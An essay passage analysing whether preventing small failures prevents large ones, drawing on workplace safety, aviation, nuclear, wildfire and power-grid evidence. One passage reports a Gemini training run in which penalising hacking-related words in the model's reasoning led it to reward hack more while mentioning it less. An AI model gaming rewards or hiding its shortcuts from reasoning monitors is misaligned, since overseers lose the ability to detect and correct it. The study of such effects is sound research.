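Waymo's safety page contains some indirect evidence that experience has helped. A statistical example on the page uses figures from an earlier stage of the service, when the cars had been in 34 crashes with an airbag deployment over 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million miles. By June 2026 the total had reached about 80, so the cars had about 46 such crashes over the next 200 million miles, or 0.23 per million. Chance alone would produce such a large fall in the rate only about one time in a thousand. The human benchmark hardly changed, from 1.65 to 1.61 per million miles, so a move to easier streets is unlikely to explain the fall.

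One would expect a falling crash rate if engineers were finding failures and removing their causes. But better sensors or general software improvements could also have lowered the rate, and changes in how the company counts crashes may have contributed to the drop.

Waymo has never relied only on fixing failures as they arise. It tests software in simulation and reviews the safety of each release before using it on public roads. It has chosen cities with little snow, and its remote staff handle situations that the software cannot. Keeping the cars off freeways reduces the danger from closed lanes but does not fix the underlying fault. Some of the safety advantage over human drivers probably existed from the start, since the software does not get drunk or look at a phone, and Waymo designed it to obey speed limits.

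Crash rates for each version of the software would help separate these effects, especially if they showed what happened after particular fixes. Waymo mostly combines the versions, because dividing the miles among them would leave too few crashes for a reliable comparison.

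## Whether small failures share causes with catastrophes

Waymo's cars hurt nobody when they drove into closed lanes, but the same mistake could kill someone, so fixing it early may prevent deaths. Wentworth's third premise, that small failures and large ones have different causes, implies that fixing small failures rarely prevents large ones. The calculations for the fire insurer were all based on that premise.

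Wentworth's remark about the insurer losing its "warning bells" is hard to reconcile with the premise. A commenter on *What's Hard About Long Tails?* asked why preventing small fires would remove any warning of an unrelated supervolcano. A small fire can warn of a particular large one only if the two share a cause, and then fixing that cause should help prevent the large one. Fires with separate causes could still give a vaguer warning, since their sizes help the insurer estimate α.

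### The accident triangle

Specialists in workplace safety have argued for most of a century about whether small failures share causes with catastrophes. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, published a now-famous ratio of one major injury to 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that injure nobody. According to the Open University's *Assessing risk in engineering, work and life*, he drew on work with around 1,500 organisations. Textbooks usually show the ratio as a triangle, with the major injury at the top.

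In the 1960s Frank Bird extended the triangle and used it to argue that minor and major accidents have similar causes, and that chance determines how bad the injury is. This is plausible for some hazards. Someone who trips over a loose cable may stumble, sprain a wrist or fracture their skull, and removing the cable prevents all three. If every accident worked like this and followed Heinrich's proportions, the first accident from any given cause would result in a major injury only one time in 330, so an employer who acted on every report could almost always remove the cause before it led to a major injury.

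Many safety programmes went further. *New Findings on Serious Injury and Fatality Prevention* (Krause, 2010) lists the assumptions that companies took from the triangle. One was that a measure that reduced minor injuries by 20% would also reduce major ones by 20%.

The ratio cannot support that inference, because a triangle appears whenever severe events are rarer than mild ones, whatever causes them. With α = 1.5, Wentworth's insurer has about 31 months with claims below $10 million for every month above. That is close to Heinrich's 29 minor injuries for each major one, even though Wentworth assumed that the large and small fires had separate causes.

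### Which minor accidents could have killed

In the United States, workplace deaths have fallen more slowly than minor injuries. If Krause's last assumption were true, they would have fallen at the same rate. Donald Martin and Alison Black reported in *Preventing Serious Injuries & Fatalities* (American Society of Safety Professionals, 2015) that the rate of non-fatal workplace injuries had fallen by 51% in 15 years, but the rate of deaths by only 25.5%. This gap suggests that the assumption is wrong, but companies can fail to report a sprained ankle much more easily than a death, so some of the fall in minor injuries may be due to less reporting.

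Martin and Black also examined individual accidents, using descriptions of 1,028 injuries and near misses from seven multinational companies in industries from mining to grain farming. They judged whether each accident had killed or permanently harmed someone, or realistically could if it happened again. On average, 21% of reported cases met this test. Among non-serious injuries, the share ranged from 10% to 36% across companies. A foot broken by a forklift meets the test, but one broken by stepping on a rock in the car park doesn't. At the average rate, a company could eliminate up to 79% of its reported cases without preventing any that might have killed or permanently harmed someone.

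The two groups also seemed to have different causes. Among 55 potentially deadly cases, 42% involved a breakdown in life-saving rules, such as the rule that workers must lock off a machine's power before repairing it. None of the 35 comparison cases did. Other human factors accounted for 74% of the comparison cases but only 11% of the potentially deadly ones.

Some of this difference follows from how the researchers sorted the cases. They classed accidents as potentially deadly partly because they involved a height, a vehicle or a suspended load, which helps explain why such work was common in that group.

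*The Things That Hurt People Are Not the Same as the Things…* (2024) reports a smaller but more careful comparison. Safety experts reviewed 38 construction incidents without knowing how each had ended, and voted on whether each of seven possible causes was present.

| Possible cause | Serious injuries and deaths (13) | Near misses that could have killed (12) | Minor injuries (13) |
|---|---|---|---|
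| No direct control on the hazard | 100% | 100% | 8% |
| Work plan missing or not followed | 92% | 75% | 23% |
| Workers had grown used to the risk | 77% | 75% | 85% |
| Poor response to a change | 38% | 33% | 23% |

A direct control is a safeguard, such as a guard rail, that works even if someone makes a mistake. The dangerous near misses resembled the serious injuries on all seven, while the minor injuries differed significantly on the first two causes in the table.

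However, the 100% figure for near misses is true by definition. The researchers counted an incident as a near miss only if it exposed someone to more than 1,500 joules of energy, roughly that of an adult falling two metres, with no direct control in place. The work plans are better evidence because they were not part of the definition. But with only 12 near misses, the researchers could easily have missed a real difference between those and the serious injuries.

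### Accidents with the same hazard

These studies mix many hazards. Paper cuts and falls from scaffolding have different causes, so a comparison that includes both will find that minor injuries differ from deaths. In *Fatal and non-fatal occupational accidents*, for example, Simo Salminen and colleagues compared 20 fatal accidents in Finland with 79 serious ones that people survived, and reported that the two groups differed in both the type of accident and the contributing factors. Premise 3 is stronger because it requires mild and severe cases to have separate causes even within one type of accident.

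Linda Bellamy tested this with the Dutch labour inspectorate's accident investigations. *Which management system failures are responsible for occupational accidents* (2010) describes how researchers used about 9,000 of these investigations to build 36 models of how accidents happen. In 2015 Bellamy compared fatal accidents with serious non-fatal ones involving the same hazard. According to the construction study, every cause she identified in the fatal accidents also appeared in the non-fatal ones, but "not in the same proportions". In explosions, for example, ventilation had failed in 36% of the fatal accidents and 13% of the non-fatal ones.

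Fixing a cause of small failures can be more valuable if it accounts for a larger share of fatal accidents than of non-fatal ones. If the explosions that followed a ventilation failure would not have happened with working ventilation, reliable ventilation would prevent 13% of the non-fatal accidents but 36% of the fatal ones. A company could learn from a non-fatal explosion to make its ventilation reliable, but it might give this a low priority if it ranked causes only by how often they injured people.

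Bellamy's result counts against the strict version of premise 3, but her non-fatal accidents were already serious. Records from American mines include milder events. Yorio and Moore, in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (2018), followed 27,446 mines from 2000 to 2012 and tested whether the incidents at a mine in one year predicted a death there in the next. Large mines have more incidents of every kind, so the most useful results are those that allow for hours worked and for the other types of incident:

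| One more of these in a year | Change in the odds of a death the next year |
|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | +37% |
| Injury causing lost or restricted days | no significant change |
| Injury needing only medical treatment | no significant change |
| Reportable incident with no injury | +2% |

Incidents that hurt nobody may have predicted deaths, when ordinary injuries did not, because American mines have to report only certain kinds, including fires, explosions and unplanned roof falls. About three-quarters of the 22,140 in the study were falls of rock from the roof or from the face where miners were digging, and many could have killed someone standing underneath. By these estimates, about 16 reported incidents without injury are as strong a warning as one disabling injury.

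Near misses can predict deaths even if fixing them would not have saved anyone. A mine with weak rock or careless managers will probably have more roof falls and more deaths, but propping up one section of roof may change neither the rock nor the managers. Yorio and Moore still expected that reducing minor incidents would reduce deaths, though by an unknown proportion.

### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a tower with flammable liquid while restarting a unit. The liquid overflowed into a blowdown drum, a vessel for collecting such releases, which vented into the open air. The resulting vapour cloud exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. It was the worst industrial accident in the United States since 1990, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007). All 15 died in or near trailers, some only 121 feet from the drum.

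BP's improving injury figures gave its executives a false sense of security, according to *Anatomy of a Tragedy*, an account of the disaster in the trade magazine EHS Today. Carolyn Merritt, the CSB's chair, said that BP had judged its safety by injuries to individual workers, from causes such as slips, falls and vehicle accidents (Oil & Gas Journal, *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*). Handrails, better footwear and careful driving can prevent most of these injuries, but they don't stop a tower from overflowing.

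The federal workplace safety regulator made a similar mistake by choosing which sites to inspect largely by their injury rates. The board concluded that this had drawn attention away from rarer catastrophes, CBS News reported. The regulator had carried out only one planned inspection of how the refinery controlled its hazardous processes, in 1998.

The Texas City explosion shows that a company can prevent many small accidents without reducing the risk of a large one, and it is often used as evidence for premise 3. But many small failures that shared a cause with the explosion came before it. The board's investigators found eight earlier serious releases of flammable material from the same drum and its stack between 1994 and 2004, and high liquid levels in the tower during most earlier start-ups. The refinery's owners (Amoco until 1999, then BP) could have replaced the drum after any of the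 releases, but attempts to do so failed because of cost. The owners' injury statistics did not count these small failures.

According to *Beyond the Safety Triangle*, the safety researcher Andrew Hale thought the causes of major and minor accidents generally overlap very little. But he similarly thought that companies should work out which scenarios could lead to a disaster and concentrate on incidents that belong to them.

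### Aviation's record

Airlines have used near misses in this way for decades. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what the controller's clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

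The United States set up a national reporting system soon afterwards, and NASA has run it since 1976. Pilots, controllers and others can report mistakes in confidence, and a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. NASA removes the names and alerts people who can act on the hazards, so a near miss at one airline can lead to fixes at every airline.

Arnold Barnett of MIT and his former student Jan Reig Torra measured how the worldwide risk of dying on a commercial flight has changed. The figures below come from Fortune (2025) and MIT News.

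| Period | Passenger boardings per death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

The risk fell by a factor of 39, halving about every nine years. The rate of improvement in aviation has not slowed, although Wentworth expected each round of correction to achieve less than the last. Growth in air travel may partly explain this. If the causes of crashes have evenly spread rates, the crash rate halves each time total flying experience doubles, and airlines have kept adding experience quickly.

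These figures are averages over many years because deaths vary so much from year to year. In 2017, only seven of the four billion passengers on scheduled flights died in accidents (Barnett, 2019, *Airline Safety*). At the average rate for 2008 to 2017, about 500 would have died.

The long decline is strong evidence that correction can work, but weaker evidence that correcting precursors prevents crashes, because investigators also learned from the crashes themselves, and manufacturers introduced more reliable engines and instruments that warn pilots of high ground. The harm from one crash also has a practical limit. The deadliest accident so far, a collision between two jumbo jets in Tenerife in 1977, killed 583 people, and few airliners carry more than about 500. Most expected deaths are therefore in crashes of sizes that investigators have already seen.

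Even in aviation, people sometimes fail to act on near misses. In January 2025 an army helicopter collided with an airliner near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB found that helicopters and airliners near the airport had come within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically of each other 85 times between October 2021 and December 2024.

### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

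The nuclear industry missed an even closer match. On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and cooling water escaped from the reactor system. A gauge showed a high water level in one part of the system, so the operators thought there was too much water and cut back the emergency supply. After about 20 minutes they realised the valve was open and blocked the leak by closing another valve. The reactor was fairly new and running at only 9% of full power, and the incident did not damage its core.

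Bert Dunn, an engineer at the reactor's designer, Babcock & Wilcox, warned colleagues in a February 1978 memo that the same mistake at full power could quite possibly have uncovered the core and damaged the fuel. He recommended new instructions for operators, but the company did not send them to its customers in time.

On 28 March 1979 the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in another Babcock & Wilcox reactor, this one running at 97% of full power. The same kind of reading misled the operators, who cut back the emergency water and did not notice the open valve for more than two hours. About half of the core melted. Very little radiation escaped, but the accident destroyed the reactor. The presidential commission on the accident found that such valves had stuck open nine times before at Babcock & Wilcox plants.

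The two accidents began in almost the same way but did different amounts of harm, largely because of the reactor's power and how long operators took to find the leak. This is what Bird meant by saying that luck determines severity. The accidents are also a clear counterexample to premise 3. Better instructions after the first would probably have prevented most of the damage in the second, but correction failed because the lesson did not reach the people who needed it.

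### Scoring a near miss

Nobody was injured at Davis-Besse that day, so an injury rate would not have reflected the incident. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used a better measure since 1979. Its Accident Sequence Precursor programme estimates how likely each incident was to damage a reactor's core.

The analysts start with a model of the plant that lists combinations of equipment failures and human errors that could damage the core. They mark whatever failed in the incident as failed and give everything else its usual chance of failing. The result is the conditional probability of core damage, given what had already gone wrong.

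Suppose a nuclear plant loses its normal supply of cooling water and one of its two backup pumps fails to start. The core will be damaged only if the second pump also fails (a 1 in 100 chance) and the operators then fail to cool the core another way (a 1 in 50 chance). The conditional probability of core damage, given the incident, is therefore 1/100 × 1/50, or 1 in 5,000. If the second pump had been out of service for repairs, that probability would have been 1 in 50. Neither incident harms anyone, but the second is 100 times as serious by this measure.

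The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls an incident at a nuclear plant a precursor if the probability that it would lead to core damage was at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if it was at least one in a thousand. When a fault leaves the plant vulnerable but nothing else goes wrong, the NRC's analysts calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant found that leaking acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Nothing had burst, but the analysts estimated that the damage had added about 6 in 1,000 to the probability of core damage.

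Regulators can also use such scores to estimate the risk of an accident that has not happened. If a country's reactors had ten incidents a year like the first in the pump example, those incidents would lead to core damage about once every 500 years. Regulators would not have to wait centuries to find out whether a new safety measure was reducing that risk.

However, the scores can be wrong if the model is incomplete or inaccurate. An accident that the analysts have not thought of gets no score. The analysts may also underestimate the chance that two safeguards will fail together. If the first pump failed because of a maintenance mistake, and the same team had serviced the second, the second pump might have a 1 in 10 chance of failing instead of 1 in 100, which would make the incident ten times as serious.

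### How much a shared cause is worth

The fire insurer can show how far shared causes weaken Wentworth's conclusion. Suppose a fraction *f* of the fires above $25 million, at every size, come from causes that also start smaller fires. The company removes each of these causes after a small fire. It prevents all the fires up to $25 million and a fraction *f* of the larger ones, which leaves

residual harm = (1 − *f*) × tail share above $25 million × original expected harm.

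With no cap on claims, the expected monthly losses are:

| Share of large fires with a shared cause (*f*) | Loss left if α = 1.1 | Loss left if α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before any correction | $11.0 million | $3.0 million |
| 0 (Wentworth's assumption) | $8.0 million | $0.60 million |
| 25% | $6.0 million | $0.45 million |
| 50% | $4.0 million | $0.30 million |
| 75% | $2.0 million | $0.15 million |
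| 90% | $0.8 million | $0.06 million |

With α = 1.1, correction removes only 28% of the expected loss if no causes are shared, but 64% if half are. The company becomes profitable when *f* reaches about 69%. With α = 1.5, it is already profitable when *f* is zero, so shared causes matter less.

The formula assumes that a small fire always comes first and that the company applies the lesson everywhere. If a cause starts only three small fires for every large one, the large one will come first a quarter of the time. If the lesson reaches only half of the buildings at risk, as when a warning stays inside one airline, fixing the causes of small fires will prevent only 25% of the large ones when *f* is 50%.

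On the other hand, a large accident often needs several things to go wrong together. The deaths at Texas City required an overfilled tower, a drum that vented into the open air and occupied trailers nearby. Removing any one of these would have prevented most or all of the deaths. Suppose a catastrophe needs *n* such conditions, and each has an independent probability *f* of having appeared in a smaller failure and been fixed. The catastrophe then remains possible with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*. If *n* is 3 and *f* is 30%, this probability is 34%, so fixing the causes of smaller failures would prevent about two-thirds of such catastrophes, even though most of the conditions behind them had never appeared before.

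The assumption most favourable to correction is that *f* is the same for fires of every size. If instead half of the fires between $25 million and $1 billion shared a cause with small ones, but none above $1 billion did, the company would expect to lose $6.7 million a month rather than $4.0 million, with α = 1.1. The workplace studies cannot show whether *f* falls with size like this, because they contain little evidence about accidents that kill many people at once. Martin and Black deliberately left out fires and explosions with several deaths. Yorio and Moore recorded only whether a mine had any deaths in a year, so a disaster that killed dozens of miners counted the same as an accident that killed one.

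## Whether suppressing small failures makes large ones worse

Fixing small failures may do little to prevent large ones if the two share few causes. In *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, Wentworth suggested that it could even do damage, because the insurer would lose its "warning bells". People who study wildfires, power grids and nuclear reactors have made similar claims.

Suppressing small failures could make large ones worse in three ways. Small failures may use up a hazard that would otherwise accumulate, as small fires burn dead wood. Engineers may tune a system so closely to the disturbances they know that it becomes fragile to others. People may also rely on small failures as warnings, and stop preparing for large ones when the warnings stop. Each mechanism needs its own evidence because one can occur without the others. For example, a hazard can accumulate while people can still see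 it, and warnings can stop while the hazard stays the same.

Preventing small failures raises the share of losses that come from large ones, but that alone does not increase the danger. If the insurer with α = 1.5 prevents every claim up to $25 million, larger claims go from 20% of its expected losses to 100%, but it has no more large fires than before. Prevention backfires only if large fires become more frequent or more costly. To cancel the whole benefit, their frequency would have to rise by a factor of 1/s, where s is the share of expected losses that came from claims above $25 million before prevention. Large fires would have to become five times as frequent if α is 1.5, but only 38% more frequent if α is 1.1, so a modest side effect can outweigh the benefit of prevention when the tail is heavy.

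### Fires that escape suppression

American firefighters contain 97% to 99% of wildfires before they reach 300 acres, and the largest 1% of fires account for 98% of the area burned. Kreider, Higuera and colleagues (2024), in *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change*, used a simulation to estimate how much firefighting contributes to this pattern. They generated sets of 1,000 fires, each fire with its own weather, and ran every fire under five policies. One policy was to do nothing. Three applied ordinary suppression, which puts out mild fires far more easily than intense ones, at three different strengths. The fifth, "progressive suppression", let mild fires burn and concentrated on the intense ones.

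Under the strongest ordinary suppression, the largest 1% of fires accounted for 91% of the area burned, compared with 4% when nobody fought the fires. The share of each fire that burned at high severity more than doubled on average. Average severity rose as much as it would have over 102 years of climate change without suppression. Kreider and colleagues call this the "suppression bias". Firefighters remove the mild fires, so the fires that remain are mostly extreme.

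The jump from 4% to 91% is the same kind of change in proportions as the insurer's and does not show a fatter tail. In the simulation, suppression could only slow or stop a fire's spread, so it never made a fire larger, and the total area burned fell. The model also treated each fire as unaffected by earlier ones, so fuel left unburned by one fire could not feed the next. Kreider and colleagues studied extra fuel only by varying the amount directly. They think their results may therefore understate the full effect of suppression, but the results are not evidence that hazard accumulates.

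The simulation did show a danger in how quickly conditions can change. As the climate dried, the area burned doubled every 14 years under the strongest suppression, compared with every 39 years without suppression. The burned area with suppression started much lower, and in this model it could catch up with the area burned without suppression but never exceed it. However, people who had built homes and set budgets based on the low level would have less time to adapt.

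Progressive suppression, which lets mild fires burn, reduced the share of each fire that burned at high severity by about 15% to 17% compared with no suppression. Whether suppression makes fires more severe therefore depends on which fires people put out. Kreider and colleagues acknowledge that letting mild fires burn is not always practical or safe, especially near houses.

Suppression does not always increase the share of burning that comes from the largest fires. *How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes*, another simulation study, found that strong active firefighting in Mediterranean landscapes reduced the area burned by up to about 89%, and that large fires accounted for a smaller share of what still burned. A weaker strategy, in which firefighters took advantage of opportunities left by recent fires, reduced the area by only 9% to 11%.

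### Whether unburned fuel makes later fires worse

Whether fuel left by suppression increases total harm depends on how fast the fuel builds up and how strongly it affects damage. Suppose a hillside burns every five years, and firefighters then start putting out nine fires in ten, so it burns every 50 years. Each remaining fire has ten times as much fuel as before if fuel builds up at a steady rate, but only four times as much if it levels off after 20 years. The table shows how the average damage per year changes.

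| How damage depends on fuel | Fuel keeps building up | Fuel levels off after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to fuel | unchanged | 60% lower |
| With the square of fuel | 10 times as high | 60% higher |

The individual fires become worse in every case. Suppression increases the total harm only in the bottom row, and by a large factor only if fuel keeps building up.

Ecologists have argued over whether suppressing small fires makes large ones worse in chaparral, the dense shrubland of southern California and northern Baja California. In a 1983 article in *Science*, the geographer Richard Minnich used satellite images from 1972 to 1980 to compare fires on both sides of the border. American agencies had fought chaparral fires for decades, while Mexican authorities had mostly let them burn. Minnich found that fires were smaller and more numerous on the Mexican side, although the total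 area burned was similar. He argued that frequent small fires create a patchwork in which young brush stops later fires from spreading, and that suppression lets the patches merge into large areas of old brush.

Jon Keeley, C. J. Fotheringham and Marco Morais disputed this in the same journal in 1999, using Californian fire records going back to 1910. They found that the average fire had not become larger as suppression continued, and that large fires did not depend on old brush. In their view, the hot, dry Santa Ana winds can drive a fire through brush of almost any age. They thought suppression had roughly offset the growing number of fires that people start.

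Both kinds of evidence have weaknesses. The two sides of a border can differ in wind, land use and the number of people starting fires, so a single comparison cannot isolate the effect of firefighting. The Californian records avoid that problem, but some agencies were already fighting fires when the records began, so they may not include a period without suppression. If Keeley and colleagues are right about the winds, chaparral belongs in the right-hand column, where suppression does limited harm and may do good. This may not hold for forests where frequent ground fires used to clear dead wood and saplings without killing the large trees.

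### Power grids that run closer to their limits

Hazard can also build up as a safety margin shrinks. Ian Dobson, Benjamin Carreras and colleagues built a computer model of a power grid that develops over many years. Customers gradually use more electricity, and lines sometimes fail at random. When a line fails, its power shifts to other lines, which may overload and fail too. After a blackout, engineers strengthen the lines that were overloaded.

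In the model, this iterative correction never ends. Rising demand pushes the grid towards its limits and the upgrades pull it back, so it settles near the point where one failure can occasionally spread across much of the network. The sizes of the simulated blackouts then have a power-law tail over much of their range, as those of real North American blackouts appear to.

In 2003 the group used the model to test several ways of preventing blackouts. In one test, they assumed operators could relieve overloads as long as only a few lines were affected. Small blackouts became rarer, but large ones became more frequent. Other measures can make blackouts of every size rarer, although the ratio of large to small ones may stay about the same.

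The difference probably arises because small blackouts trigger upgrades. If operators prevent the blackout but nobody strengthens the line, demand keeps growing until more lines are overloaded than the operators can handle. The company could avoid this by treating each prevented blackout as a reason to upgrade. In a real grid, engineers also strengthen lines based on forecasts, so the effect may be weaker than in the model.

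### Designs tuned to known disturbances

In 1999, Jean Carlson and John Doyle described a different trade-off, which they called highly optimized tolerance. They illustrated it with a forest on a square grid, where each cell contains a tree or is empty. A spark lands on one cell and burns every tree connected to it. The aim is to have as many trees as possible left after the fire.

If the trees are in random places, planting more helps only until they fill about 59% of the cells. Beyond that density, most of the trees are connected, and a single spark can burn nearly all of them. A forester who knows where sparks usually land can do much better by leaving lines of empty cells as firebreaks. The best layout has many small compartments where sparks are common and a few large ones where they are rare. Most fires are then small, but a spark in an unlikely place causes a very large one, and fire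 sizes follow a power law.

A simplified forest with two halves shows the drawback of the tuning. Suppose 100 sparks a year land in the western half and one lands in the eastern half. Each spark burns one compartment, which then regrows. The forester has a fixed total length of firebreak, and doubling the length in one half cuts the area of each compartment there to a quarter. If *p* is the number of sparks and *r* the length of firebreak in a half, the average area burned there is proportional to *p*/*r*². The total area burned is smallest when *p*/*r*³ is the same in both halves, so the area of a compartment should be proportional to *p*^(−2/3).

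| | Firebreaks spread evenly | Firebreaks tuned to the sparks |
|---|---|---|
| Area of a western compartment | 1 km² | 0.37 km² |
| Area of an eastern compartment | 1 km² | 8.0 km² |
| Average area burned per year | 101 km² | 45 km² |
| The same if the sparks change sides | 101 km² | 796 km² |

The tuned forest has a fatter tail, because its largest fire is eight times the size of any fire in the evenly divided forest, but on average it loses less than half as much area. If harm is proportional to area and sparks keep falling in the same places, the fatter tail is a sign that the effort was well spent. If the sparks move to the other side of the forest, the tuned forest loses almost eight times as much as the evenly divided one. A forester who relies on the record of past fires is therefore assuming that future sparks will fall in the same places.

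Iterative correction can produce such layouts without any overall plan, because people put safeguards where failures have happened. Carlson and Doyle found that forests built up one tree at a time, with each tree in the best available position, developed similar compartments. But the largest fire grows only because the forester moves firebreaks from the east to the west. If the forester added firebreaks in the west without taking any from the east, western fires would shrink and eastern fires would stay the same size. Correction fattens the tail in this way only if it takes money, attention or materials from protection against rarer events, or encourages people to use the system more heavily.

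### Lost warnings

Small fires may help an insurer judge the risk of larger ones, though not of supervolcanoes. Preventing small fires doesn't make a large one more likely, but it does remove warnings, which matters only if people would have used them to prepare.

If one power law with α = 1.5 covers fires of all sizes, 30 years of monthly claims would let the insurer estimate α to within about 0.16. If the insurer had prevented every claim up to $25 million from the start, it would have seen only about three claims in that time, far too few for a useful estimate. An insurer that began preventing fires later could keep using its old records, but it could not tell from them whether new buildings or a drier climate had changed the risk.

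Preventing small failures also differs from preventing people from seeing them. A recent example comes from training AI. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score through a shortcut that its developers did not intend. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not used for any product, in which the scoring also penalised signs of such shortcuts in the written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

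| | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words related to hacking in the reasoning | 61% less frequent |
| Features of the solutions associated with hacking | 26% more frequent |
| Share of hacks that the model did not mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the solutions are a fair guide to the number of hacks, hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning became about four times as common, while those it did mention fell by only about 10%. Anyone who counted suspicious words would have thought that hacking had more than halved, when it had grown. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, the model kept talking about hacking roughly as much as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

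Google's result is good evidence that correcting the sign of a failure instead of its cause can remove a warning. It does not show that large failures became more likely. It also differs from the insurer's case, where the fires actually stopped. A closer parallel is a company that pays managers a bonus for low injury figures and finds that workers report fewer injuries.

### Nuclear accidents before and after Three Mile Island

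It is hard to test whether safety measures have fattened a real-world tail, because the test requires records of enough large failures both before and after the measures. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) made this comparison for nuclear power in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*. They collected 174 accidents from 1946 to 2014 at power plants and in the rest of the nuclear fuel cycle, from mines to fuel factories. They counted any event that killed someone or caused at least $50,000 of damage. The cost of each accident included destroyed property, clean-up, evacuation, lost output and fines, plus $6 million for each death.

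The yearly rate of nuclear accidents costing at least $20 million, measured per reactor, more than halved around the time of the Chernobyl disaster in 1986. It has since been fairly stable, at an estimated two or three accidents a year for every 1,000 reactors, or about one a year worldwide.

The costs also seemed to change, shortly after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island:

| Accidents costing at least $20 million | Before 1980 | 1980–2014 |
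|---|---|---|
| Number | 44 | 59 |
| Median cost | $283 million | $77 million |
| Shape of the tail | exponential, so very large costs are very rare | power law with α of about 0.55 |

In the published version of *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2017) reported much the same pattern with revised data. The median cost had fallen by a factor of about 3.5, while a tail with α between 0.5 and 0.6 had appeared. Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 events combined.

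In the 2015 version, the researchers concluded that moderate accidents had become rarer and extreme ones more frequent. They linked this to a wider pattern in which better control of a complex system suppresses small events but leads to larger ones. Wheatley later told Hakner (2016), in *Risk of another Chernobyl or Fukushima type accident plausible, experts say*, that the industry's responses to past accidents "did not sufficiently remove the possibility of extreme disasters". This is a weaker claim, because it would be true even if the responses had left the tail unchanged.

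### What the test compares

The main statistical evidence for a change is a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the share of accidents above each cost in the two periods and measures the largest difference. If nothing had changed, a difference this large would arise by chance about 1.5% of the time (p = 0.015).

With 44 earlier accidents and 59 later ones, that p-value corresponds to a gap of about 31 percentage points. The very largest accidents cannot account for this gap, because by the preprint's figures only one earlier accident (2%) and three later ones (5%) cost more than $6 billion, a difference of about three points. The test is therefore good evidence that typical costs changed, but almost no evidence that the tail became fatter.

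The earlier accidents were more likely to exceed any given cost up to about $3.5 billion. Eleven of the 44 earlier accidents cost more than $1.3 billion, compared with four of the 59 after 1980. The later accidents have a fatter tail only above about $3.5 billion, where the tail consists of Chernobyl, Fukushima and a 1995 accident at Tsuruga in Japan. If those three had been distributed at random among the 103 accidents, there would have been about an 18% chance of all three coming after 1980.

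Chance is an even better explanation because fewer reactors were running before 1980. The world's reactors accumulated about 2,000 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year) before then, compared with 13,892 from 1980 to 2014. At the later rate of one accident above $15 billion every 4,600 reactor-years, there would have been a 65% chance of none before 1980, so the absence of one is weak evidence that the risk was lower then.

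Wheatley and colleagues also looked for "dragon kings", extreme events too large to belong to the same distribution as the smaller ones. The radiation releases at Kyshtym in the Soviet Union in 1957, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima stood out as such events. If these accidents run out of control through a different process from minor leaks, studying minor leaks may not help to prevent them. But two of the four happened before 1980, so the four do not support the idea that runaway accidents appeared only after the reforms.

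The evidence for a separate group is also fairly weak. The p-value was 0.04 for radiation, with only 15 releases in the sample, and about 0.1 for costs. Wheatley and Sornette (2015) warn in *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* that such tests are highly sensitive to the distribution assumed for the ordinary events.

### Reporting and disputed costs

Part of the fall in the median may come from better reporting. Wheatley and colleagues thought it plausible that the industry both improved safety and reported more small events after Three Mile Island. No more than 44 unreported accidents before 1980, each costing between $20 million and $77 million, would be needed to bring the earlier median down to the later one.

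Hofert and Wüthrich (2013), in *Statistical Review of Nuclear Power Accidents*, found signs of such a bias in an older version of the data. American reports became unusually frequent after Three Mile Island, and they thought this might be an overreaction to the accident. More than half of the recorded losses below $20 million were American, and some came from events as minor as a worker falling through an unmarked manhole.

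Better reporting may explain much of the change in typical costs, but it cannot explain everything. It would have increased the recorded accident rate, so the true rate probably fell by more than the records show. The industry also could not have overlooked an accident on the scale of Fukushima in earlier decades, though the change in the tail still depends on a few extreme events.

The tail may also have been heavy all along. Hofert and Wüthrich treated 61 accidents from 1957 to 2011 as a single group, with no break around 1980, and still estimated α below 1. Their estimates ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, depending on the method and how many accidents they included. The highest estimate used only the 19 largest losses, and its 95% range is about 0.4 to 1.2.

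The costs are uncertain. Hofert and Wüthrich used an early estimate of $28 billion for Fukushima, while the later studies used $166 billion. Between the 2015 and 2016 lists, the estimate for Chernobyl rose from $32 billion to $259 billion, and the estimate for Three Mile Island rose from $2.8 billion to $11 billion. Chernobyl and Fukushima cost about 2.5 times as much as all the other accidents combined using the 2015 figures, and nearly five times as much using the 2016 figures.

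These revisions affect the most important comparison, harm per reactor-year. The table below is a rough calculation from the 15 costliest accidents on each list, which account for most of the recorded damage.

| | Before 1980 | 1980–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Damage, 2015 list | $33 billion | $216 billion |
| Damage per reactor-year, 2015 list | $17 million | $16 million |
| Damage, 2016 list | $24 billion | $446 billion |
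| Damage per reactor-year, 2016 list | $12 million | $32 million |

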